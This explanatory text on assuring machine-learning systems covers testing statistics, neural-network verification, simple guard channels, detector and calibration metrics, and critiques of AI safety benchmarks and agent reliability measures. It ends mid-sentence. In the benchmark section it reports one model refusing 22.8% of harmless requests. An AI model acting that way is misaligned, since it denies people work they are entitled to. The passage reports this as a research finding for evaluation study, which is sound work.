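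Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior distribution. In the version that Zhao and colleagues propose, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate that current technology can achieve. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the system meets the required failure rate p, and reports that confidence.

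With no failures, the least favourable distribution has only two points. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p, which is unacceptable but as hard as possible to detect. The confidence after n failure-free hours is then approximately

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose the truck's engineers want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million hours. A simple, thoroughly verified monitor checks the network, so they are already 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million hours. Solving for n gives about 750,000 failure-free hours, a quarter of the 3 million that the 3/n rule requires.

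The saving depends on the 90% prior confidence. At 50%, the engineers need about 3 million hours and gain nothing, and at 10% they need 5.2 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving the figure from history, by asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. Such a history exists for simple protective devices but is much harder to find for trained networks, because there is not yet an established way to prove their design correct.

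The method is also demanding after a failure. Suppose one failure occurs, and the engineers had assumed that the failure rate could be no lower than one in a trillion hours. The least favourable distribution now places the 90% at that rate, where a failure is nearly impossible, so the failure counts heavily against the optimistic belief. The engineers would need about 14.6 million hours in total, three times as many as the ordinary calculation requires after one failure.

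Even in the good case, prior evidence reduces the testing needed by a factor of four, which is small compared with the difference between SIL levels. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same 90% confidence that the rate is a hundred times lower than the target would still leave 750 million hours of testing. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain impractical to verify.

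### A failure budget for the network

Braband and Schäbe use a simple example to illustrate their proposal to give the network a share of the permitted failure rate. A system sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement, which is normally distributed within each group. The system learns each group's mean and spread from sample data, then classifies everything below a cut-off as "left" and everything above it as "right". Classifying a "left" object as "right" is dangerous.

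For a protective function that acts on demand, SIL 1 permits a probability of failure of at most 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allow 0.05 for hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. The algorithm's share includes 0.025 for dangerous misclassifications and 0.025 for the possibility that the learned values are wrong, split equally between the mean and the spread.

The second half matters because training data are limited. If the engineers knew the true distribution, they could place the cut-off about 2.0 standard deviations above the "left" mean. With only 100 "left" examples, they have to use pessimistic estimates of the mean and the spread, which moves the cut-off to about 2.6. The system then misclassifies more "right" objects, which is the harmless kind of error.

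A budget also shows how reliable the truck's network must be to meet a safety target. Suppose the stop function is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours, the network is allotted half of that, and someone steps into the truck's path ten times an hour. The network can then miss at most one person in 20 million. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 60 million encounters without a miss to support that figure.

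The calculation works in the simple example because Braband and Schäbe assume that the measurements are normally distributed. No comparable formula describes all the camera images that a warehouse can produce. Braband and Schäbe present this as an open research problem and reduce it to a small case, in which an unknown process generates points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. They ask what assumptions would permit a safety argument and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice.

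### What formal verification proves

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs, which may be infinite, and a property of the output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove, without sampling, that every input in the set produces an output with that property. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

Most verifiers start by calculating limits on what each part of the network can output. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose two such units receive x and −x, where x lies between −1 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. The engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding their separate limits only shows that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is negative,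 the first unit outputs 0. Otherwise, the second unit outputs 0. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰. Good verifiers calculate tighter bounds to avoid most of the splits.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of 45 small networks developed for it. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when the other aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took between seconds and days,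 and some never finished.

These networks are now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific situation in which the network breaks the rule.

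Verifiers can also handle some much larger networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, including all 18 about an image network with 138 million parameters. But architecture matters as much as size. For two vision transformers, which belong to the same family of designs as language models, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries. These transformers were very small, with two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

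Another verifier, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries as proved. It is hard to know whether to believe this result, because the test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, which left the competition little chance of catching a false report. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer somewhere in the main competition. The winner gave one, in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The second-placed verifier gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. An assurance case that relies on a verifier therefore needs evidence about the verifier as well. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to produce a proof for each property they report as proved.

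### Why proof of robustness is not proof of safety

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a person, so verifiers for image networks usually prove something narrower. They start with one correctly classified image and prove that its classification stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount, often 1/255 of the brightness scale.

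For the truck, such a proof might start from an image of a standing worker. It would cover slight camera noise, but not the same worker kneeling, because that changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. Proofs about physical movement can be just as narrow. In one test in the 2026 competition, verifiers checked whether a network still recognised an indoor object after the camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. The leading verifiers proved 93 of the 100 queries, but a truck rolling over a joint in the floor shakes its camera by far more than these amounts.

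A stable answer can also be wrong. If the network mistakes a kneeling worker for empty floor, a verifier might correctly prove that this dangerous answer is robust, meaning that small changes to the input never alter it.

Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but a verifier could prove the answer correct and stable for only 66.0%.

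A proof about a system that processes language may leave out the most important part of the system. One set of tests in the competition used small networks to classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that reads the list. If the language model turns an unusual wording of the question into a very different list, the proof does not cover that wording.

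Some proofs concern safety more directly. Another test combined a controller with a mathematical model of the machine it controls. The verifiers had to determine whether the controller would keep the machine within safe limits from every state that a neural network, used as a safety certificate, marks as safe. Three verifiers settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. The systems had two to six state variables, and the proofs hold only as far as the model is accurate.

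### Moving the safety claim to the surrounding system

If neither testing nor proof can establish that a network is dependable enough, engineers can design the system so that safety depends less on the network. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Conventional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

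Braband and Schäbe reach a similar conclusion. They see two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment. Either its errors have no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple conventional system checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones.

The main difficulty is that a guard also needs information about its surroundings. A laser scanner on a warehouse truck can protect people without recognising them, because the truck can stop for any object. A car on a motorway cannot brake for every plastic bag, so its guard has to distinguish bags from children, and that usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and propose reducing the trust placed in such guards by using several different ones and limiting each to a narrow range of conditions. They also accept that many systems need some assurance of the AI component itself.

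Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, consider an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and conventional software then steers. They start by estimating the probability distribution of the network's error, then connect it to the claim that the aircraft as a whole stays within a permitted distance of the line. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which the aircraft could use during operation to switch to a backup.

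The two approaches can work together. An estimate of the network's error shows how often a guard will have to intervene, and the guard limits the damage when that estimate is wrong. To argue that failures are very rare, though, engineers have to rely mostly on the guard, because they can estimate the network's error only from the kinds of images they have collected.

### The two-channel bound

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much a simple guard can contribute. Suppose either of two channels can stop the truck. Channel A is the camera network, and channel B is a laser scanner with very simple logic. Engineers cannot just multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability that both channels fail, because a situation that is difficult for one may also be difficult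 for the other.

For channel B they use a different number, the probability that it has any design fault at all. A perfect channel never fails because of its design, so on this account the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The bound assumes the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect was settled when engineers built it and does not depend on which situation the truck meets next. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

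probability of system failure ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect

Suppose about 3,000 failure-free demands support the claim that A fails on at most one demand in a thousand, and engineers put the probability that B has a design fault at one in a hundred. The system then fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take 300,000 failure-free demands.

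The multiplication is valid if the two numbers are known, but engineers only have beliefs about them, and the same mistake could make both beliefs wrong. For example, if the specification gives too short a braking distance, both channels will send the stop signal too late. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding the probability of such a shared fault to the bound. If that probability is one in 10,000, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to about eleven in 100,000.

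The bound also does not help if B is too complex for anyone to believe it might be perfect. A second neural network is almost certain to make some mistakes, so its probability of imperfection is close to 1 and the bound is no better than for channel A alone. Hardware failures need a separate calculation, because even a perfect design cannot stop the truck if both channels depend on the same broken brake. Needless interventions by B also need a separate calculation. In a warehouse they waste some time, but a guard that wrongly overrides an aircraft's controls could cause an accident.

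This arrangement also makes updates easier to handle. When the manufacturer retrains the camera network, the old test record for channel A may no longer apply, but the laser scanner has not changed. Even if the new network failed every time, the system would still fail on at most one demand in a hundred, plus the small allowance for shared faults. Engineers can then re-establish the stronger claim with 3,000 new demands.

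## Measuring performance on test sets

By testing two detectors before release, engineers can learn which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes and under what conditions, but they cannot show that failures are extremely rare. They usually run each detector on a test set, a collection of images that were not used in training and that people have labeled with the correct answers. A program then compares the detector's answers with these labels. Which detector scores better depends on how the program counts errors.

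### Two detectors compared

Suppose a test set for the warehouse truck has 10,000 images, and 100 of them show a person in its path. Detector A finds 40 of these people and raises no false alarms. Detector B finds 95, but it also reports a person in 195 images where the path is clear. A confusion matrix sorts each detector's answers into four categories and counts them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
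|---|---|---|
| Person in path, detector reports one (true positives, TP) | 40 | 95 |
| Person in path, detector reports nobody (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 5 |
| Path clear, detector reports a person (false positives, FP) | 0 | 195 |
| Path clear, detector reports nobody (true negatives, TN) | 9,900 | 9,705 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Detector A | Detector B |
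|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 100% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 2.0% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.57 | 0.49 |

As in the earlier comparison of two networks, the more accurate detector misses more people. Here, A misses twelve times as many as B. Accuracy depends mostly on the 9,900 images of a clear path, so a detector that never reported anyone would score 99.0%, which is also higher than B's accuracy. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, leaves out the true negatives but is still higher for A, because it gives a missed person the same weight as a false alarm.

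However, B has a false-alarm rate of 2% per image. With a camera that takes ten images a second, the truck would get a false alarm about every five seconds. The truck could stop only after B detects a person in several images in a row, but it would then stop later for real people. Needless stops make the truck less available and can be dangerous, because a load can slide off or the truck behind can run into it.

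Precision also depends on how common people are in the test set. If they appeared in one image in 1,000 instead of one in 100, B's precision would fall from 33% to about 5% with no change to the detector. A hospital alert for a condition such as sepsis can have low precision for the same reason when few patients have it.

With only 100 people in the test set, even B's sensitivity is uncertain. Five misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate from under 2% to about 11%. Even if there were no misses, the 3/n rule would only support a claim that the true miss rate is below about 3%.

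A and B could even be the same network with different thresholds. Most detectors assign a confidence score to each possible detection, and engineers choose the threshold above which the truck acts on it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms.

### Measuring calibration

If the truck is to slow down when confidence is low, engineers need to know whether the confidence is accurate. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers group the detections into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that were correct:

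ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections. For 600 of them, the average confidence is 90% but only 80% are correct. For the other 400, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The formula uses absolute differences, so an overconfident detector and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

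A low calibration error does not make a detector useful. In the test set above, 1% of the images show a person, so a network that gave every image a 1% chance of showing one would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions could not be used to decide when the truck should stop.

Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It reflects accuracy as well as calibration. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure closely related to ECE had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. Results for image models were similar. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress in calibration when the model had mainly become more accurate.

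### From a hazard to a test threshold

None of these metrics shows how good a detector has to be. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives a threshold for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to show how developers can apply ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles.

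The analysis starts with two hazards. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction. A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision or make other drivers overtake suddenly. For the first hazard, engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then use the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get a permitted probability of missing any one sign. If they accepted one miss per 1,000 miles and the car met 50 signs, for instance, that probability would be 2%. (Hawkins leaves the actual figures open.)

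The camera records many frames of each sign as the car approaches, so the detector has several chances to find it. Engineers work out how many detections the car's decision software needs, and how early, assuming the highest permitted speed and poor braking conditions. In the example, the detector must therefore find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of them. It must also keep false detections within a set limit and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

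A detector can meet the 95% requirement and still miss some stop signs entirely. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and records 40 frames of each. A detector that misses two frames of every sign and one that misses all 40 frames of five signs both meet the requirement, but the car stops at every sign with the first and drives past five with the second. To match the hazard it came from, the requirement would also need to limit the number of missed frames per sign.

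Hawkins turns the three requirements into a single metric, mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws a box around each object, and the detection counts as correct if the box overlaps the true one enough. To find the average precision for one type of object, engineers lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. The mAP is the mean over all types. Hawkins requires at least 0.90 for stop signs.

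However, a car uses one confidence threshold at a time, while mAP summarises performance across all of them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP therefore does not directly give the miss rate or the number of false alarms at the threshold in use. For example, a detector that finds 90% of signs without any false alarms, and cannot find the rest at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes Hawkins's test but fails the 95% requirement that the test is meant to check. Hawkins asks developers to justify the 0.90 against all three requirements, but explains how only for the position of the sign.

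The detector must reach 0.90 over a range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The developers have about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. That is roughly 1,200 images per type, or less than one per combination on average. They add synthetic images for conditions with few real ones, such as heavy rain. The real images come from German roads, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have.

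The developers set aside a fifth of the images to choose between candidate models. People who did not work on the model then assemble separate data for the final verification, with extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These images help find weaknesses, but because difficult scenes are overrepresented, the score does not estimate how often the car would miss signs on ordinary roads.

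In the final test, the chosen model kept an mAP of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. The designers could restrict the car to lighter fog, but they would have to convert the haze setting into a visibility that the car can measure.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for the AI component. It argues that the existing standards do not explain how to do this for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. The framework supported the approval of BMW's first such system.

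### Testing in bad weather and darkness

Engineers can test robustness by altering existing images or by collecting new ones. Adding increasing amounts of haze or noise to an image isolates the effect of that one factor, but simulated haze may not look like real fog. ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers, made this approach common. *AegisBench* (2026) applies it to models that detect people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in simulated rain and all of it in simulated low light, so a good result in one condition is weak evidence of good performance in another.

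In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used real images instead. They trained five detectors on 12,424 road images from clear days, measured a baseline on 3,563 more, and tested the detectors on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. Detections needed at least 50% overlap to count.

| Condition | Test images | Fall in mAP, average of four object types | Fall in average precision for people |
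|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

Every detector performs much worse at night, but the average drop is less certain than it seems. Cars, buses, trucks and people each count for a quarter of the mAP, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. The results for trucks, which fell by 73–91%, could change a lot with a few more examples. The results for people are more reliable because they are based on 829 examples.

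Mahin and colleagues attribute the falls in performance to the weather and light alone. But the clear images come from one collection and the others from another, so the cameras and places may also have differed. Fog had only a small effect, which suggests that the change of collection did not by itself lower performance much, though a clear-weather baseline from the second collection would have settled the question.

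The study also ranks detectors by how much of their clear-weather score they keep in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN came first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. But YOLO11m had the higher average score in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45, because its clear-weather score was much higher. An engineer choosing a detector for bad weather needs the absolute score, since a detector that performs poorly in all conditions can still keep a high percentage of its clear-weather score.

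Calibration error did not reveal the problem at night. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, found 45% of people in the clear images and 25% at night, while its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.016 to 0.014. Calibration error is calculated only from the detections a network makes, because a person it misses has no confidence value. For the same reason, a truck that slows down when its detections have low confidence would not slow down for someone its network has missed.

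*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates whether using a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover some of the missed objects, with a statistical limit on the expected share of misses. This can recover only objects that the network detected with too little confidence to pass the normal threshold, and it also lets through more false alarms.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the driving plan

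All of these tests treat errors of the same kind as equal. For a moving car, a missed pedestrian ahead is far worse than a missed car parked behind it. Philion and colleagues proposed a metric that reflects this difference in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They first train a planner, a network that predicts where a car will drive, given the objects around it. They then run it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two predictions:

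PKL = Σ over future times of D(plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian and the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and these probabilities swap, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses the parked car behind and the probabilities stay the same, D is zero.

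*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with mAP for three detectors on 6,008 samples from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Both metrics ranked the detectors in the same order overall, but they differed in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. One detector had an mAP of 0.49 both when the car was standing and when it was moving slowly, but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.24. This means the detector's errors changed the car's plan much more once the car was moving.

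The result depends on the planner. This one is not given the car's route, so it cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at an intersection. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), PKL can also miss phantom objects that greatly change how a planner scores its options but barely change the path it chooses.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a metric that needs no planner and checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it really is. If a truck is ten metres ahead, estimates of nine and eleven metres have the same distance error, but only the eleven-metre estimate could make the car brake too late. They average this score with the standard nuScenes detection score, which also accounts for missed and phantom objects.

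To test the combined metric, the same group had earlier compared detectors' scores with how often simulated cars using them collided. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.925 for the combined metric, 0.806 for the standard nuScenes score and 0.699 for mAP. This is better evidence for the metric than its plausibility alone. But the evidence comes from simulation and from the metric's own designers, and although engineers can use a strong correlation to rank detectors, they can't use it to determine how often a real car would crash. Liao and colleagues also trained a complete driving model to give more weight to the near side of each object, which reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%.

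How long an error lasts also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a phantom vehicle that stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, across 39 frames. A simple count of errors would be the same for 39 phantoms that each lasted one frame, even though a car could mostly ignore those.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

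A safety benchmark for language models is typically a fixed set of prompts or scenarios with a rule for scoring the responses. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally equate safety with refusing harmful requests, although some now also consider how helpful a refusal is. Since Ren and colleagues compared benchmark scores with general capability in 2024, researchers have disputed whether the scores measure safety.

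"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) calculated a capability score for 26 chat models from their results on a range of tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. The score is the single dimension along which the models' results differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. The paper then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation between capability tests, 67.5%. Several bias tests had low correlations with capability, and on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, more capable models did worse (−66.8%).

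Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing. If a benchmark correlates highly with capability, its scores cannot separate the effect of safety work from the effect of building a bigger model. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since a model that makes fewer factual errors may well cause fewer accidents, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less prone to random accidents. They also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

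They tentatively suggested that scores on tests of what a model knows correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. Later results mostly fit this pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

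Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that how closely a safety score tracks general capability can depend on the metric, even within one benchmark. In the R-Judge benchmark, models read records of what an AI agent did and judge whether its behaviour was unsafe. The average of a model's success rates on unsafe and harmless records correlated at 0.71 with its score on a general knowledge test, while the success rate on harmless records alone correlated at 0.16.

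About 53% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, and its official metric is the F1 score, which gives no direct credit for true negatives. A model that always answered "unsafe" would therefore score 0.690, and five of the 21 models scored lower than that.

Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with two benchmarks that test agents' actions, and found that the three ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did best at not completing harmful tasks but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. These differences do not invalidate any of the benchmarks, since they measure different behaviour, but a buyer who looks at only one could choose a different model depending on which one it is. Such comparisons are also unreliable with few models. Scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off,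 but +0.02 among all 18.

A model can even score well on a safety benchmark because it often fails to give useful answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, did well on two safety benchmarks because it seldom answered coherently. Another model had the lowest risk score on one of these benchmarks but refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for a comparison model.

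*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks using concepts from safety engineering. It found that 170 tested for known risks in predefined ways and only two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. The main or only result was a pass or fail rate in 166 of the benchmarks. Single exchanges were the basis for 143, although people often have long conversations with AI systems. Classifying the benchmarks involved judgement, and Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indicative.

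They make ten recommendations, including that developers of benchmarks state which risks their benchmarks leave out, report uncertainty, record the exact version of the model and the scoring rules, and check test prompts against real conversations. Developers should also stop calling a failure rate on selected prompts a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, because the prompts are not a random sample of what users write. Most of these changes would make scores easier to interpret, but showing that a model with a better score causes less harm also requires data from use.

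### Exposure, severity and the rest of the system

Engineers can estimate risk from a failure rate only if they also know how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues estimate this risk for Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of prompts involving hate or toxicity. They multiply each rate by the subject's frequency in a collection of real conversations and get about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate or toxicity. The estimated frequencies of failure differ by a factor of about six, although the failure rates differ by a factor of only about two. The calculation assumes that users' requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's prompts, which are often deliberately difficult.

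Exposure also depends on how many people use a product. In a trial benchmark by Yu and colleagues on conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, but the estimate per conversation was higher for Claude Sonnet 5. A public health agency might care most about the total, while a parent choosing between the two would want the figure per conversation.

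Most scores also leave out severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of these give a principled reason for their levels. On a pass-or-fail test, an insult can count the same as instructions for building a weapon. The truck's test set has the same limitation, because a missed person counts once whether the truck is parking slowly or carrying a full load at top speed.

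The system around a model can make the risk much lower than a component's score suggests. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000, far lower than the miss rate of any single sensor. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out from behind a van that hides them from all three sensors, the chance that at least two miss is ten times higher, and testing each sensor separately would not reveal this shared failure.

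In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the language models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both achieved perfect safety scores because a filter blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. The scores are relevant to a customer whose requests always pass through that filter, but they do not measure how either model would respond to a harmful request that got past it.

ISO/IEC warns that better accuracy is generally not enough to ensure functional safety, and that reducing performance to a metric can hide safety problems. It recommends testing the whole system as well as its parts, both in simulation and with real machines. Simulation can cover more situations, including dangerous ones, while physical tests can uncover effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays. If a truck travels at two metres per second and its stop signal arrives half a second late, it rolls one metre further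 than planned, even if its detector found every person in the test images.

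## Measuring dependability in AI agents

A language-model agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a detector normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. Testers therefore have to run each task several times. For example, an agent handling customer service for an airline might read the airline's rules, talk to the customer, and change or cancel bookings through software tools. In tests, it might handle 90% of requests correctly.

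### What an average success rate hides

Three different agents could each have an average success rate of 90%. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of request. Agent B always succeeds on half of the kinds and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Agent C always succeeds on nine kinds out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Average success | Succeeds in all eight runs | Succeeds at least once in eight runs |
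|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% | Nearly 100% |
| Agent B | 90% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ = 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Agent C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call the share of tasks an agent completes in all k runs pass^k, and the share it completes in at least one of k runs pass@k. A programmer who can check eight attempts and keep a good one may care about pass@k, which ranks agent C last. An airline customer gets only one attempt. The airline would probably prefer agent C, because staff can take over the requests it is found to be unable to handle, whereas agent A could fail on any request.

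An early example is τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. According to The Working Prototype, the best models at first completed fewer than half of its retail tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter in all eight runs. If a model had a 50% chance of completing each task in any run, it would complete about 0.4% of them eight times in a row. A result near a quarter therefore means the model got some tasks right almost every time.

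Runs cost money, so testers often do only a few per task. Five successes in five runs are weak evidence that an agent is dependable on a task, since an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of the same result.

Errors can also accumulate within a single run. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared this to compound interest (Fortune, 2025). If an agent has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, he said, the chance of a correct result is "random". The chance of completing all 5,000 steps without any error is far below one in a billion. But this assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If the agent repairs 99 out of 100, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors rises to about 61%.

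### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure these differences. The paper reviews how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and identifies four concerns common to all these fields.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Agreement of outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
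| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad are the consequences? | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of the violations |

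The metrics for actions can detect differences between runs that have the same outcome. Suppose the airline's agent checks a customer's identity, opens the booking and charges a card. In a second run, it opens the booking before checking the identity. Both runs contain the same types of action, so the agent scores 1 on that metric. The metric for order counts how many insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one sequence into the other, divides that number by the sequence length, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two changes in a sequence of three actions give a score of 0.33. Both customers get what they asked for, but in the second run the agent opens a booking without first checking the customer's identity.

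Discrimination is the probability that the agent reports higher confidence on a task it completed than on one it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports the same confidence on every task can be well calibrated but cannot discriminate.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score:

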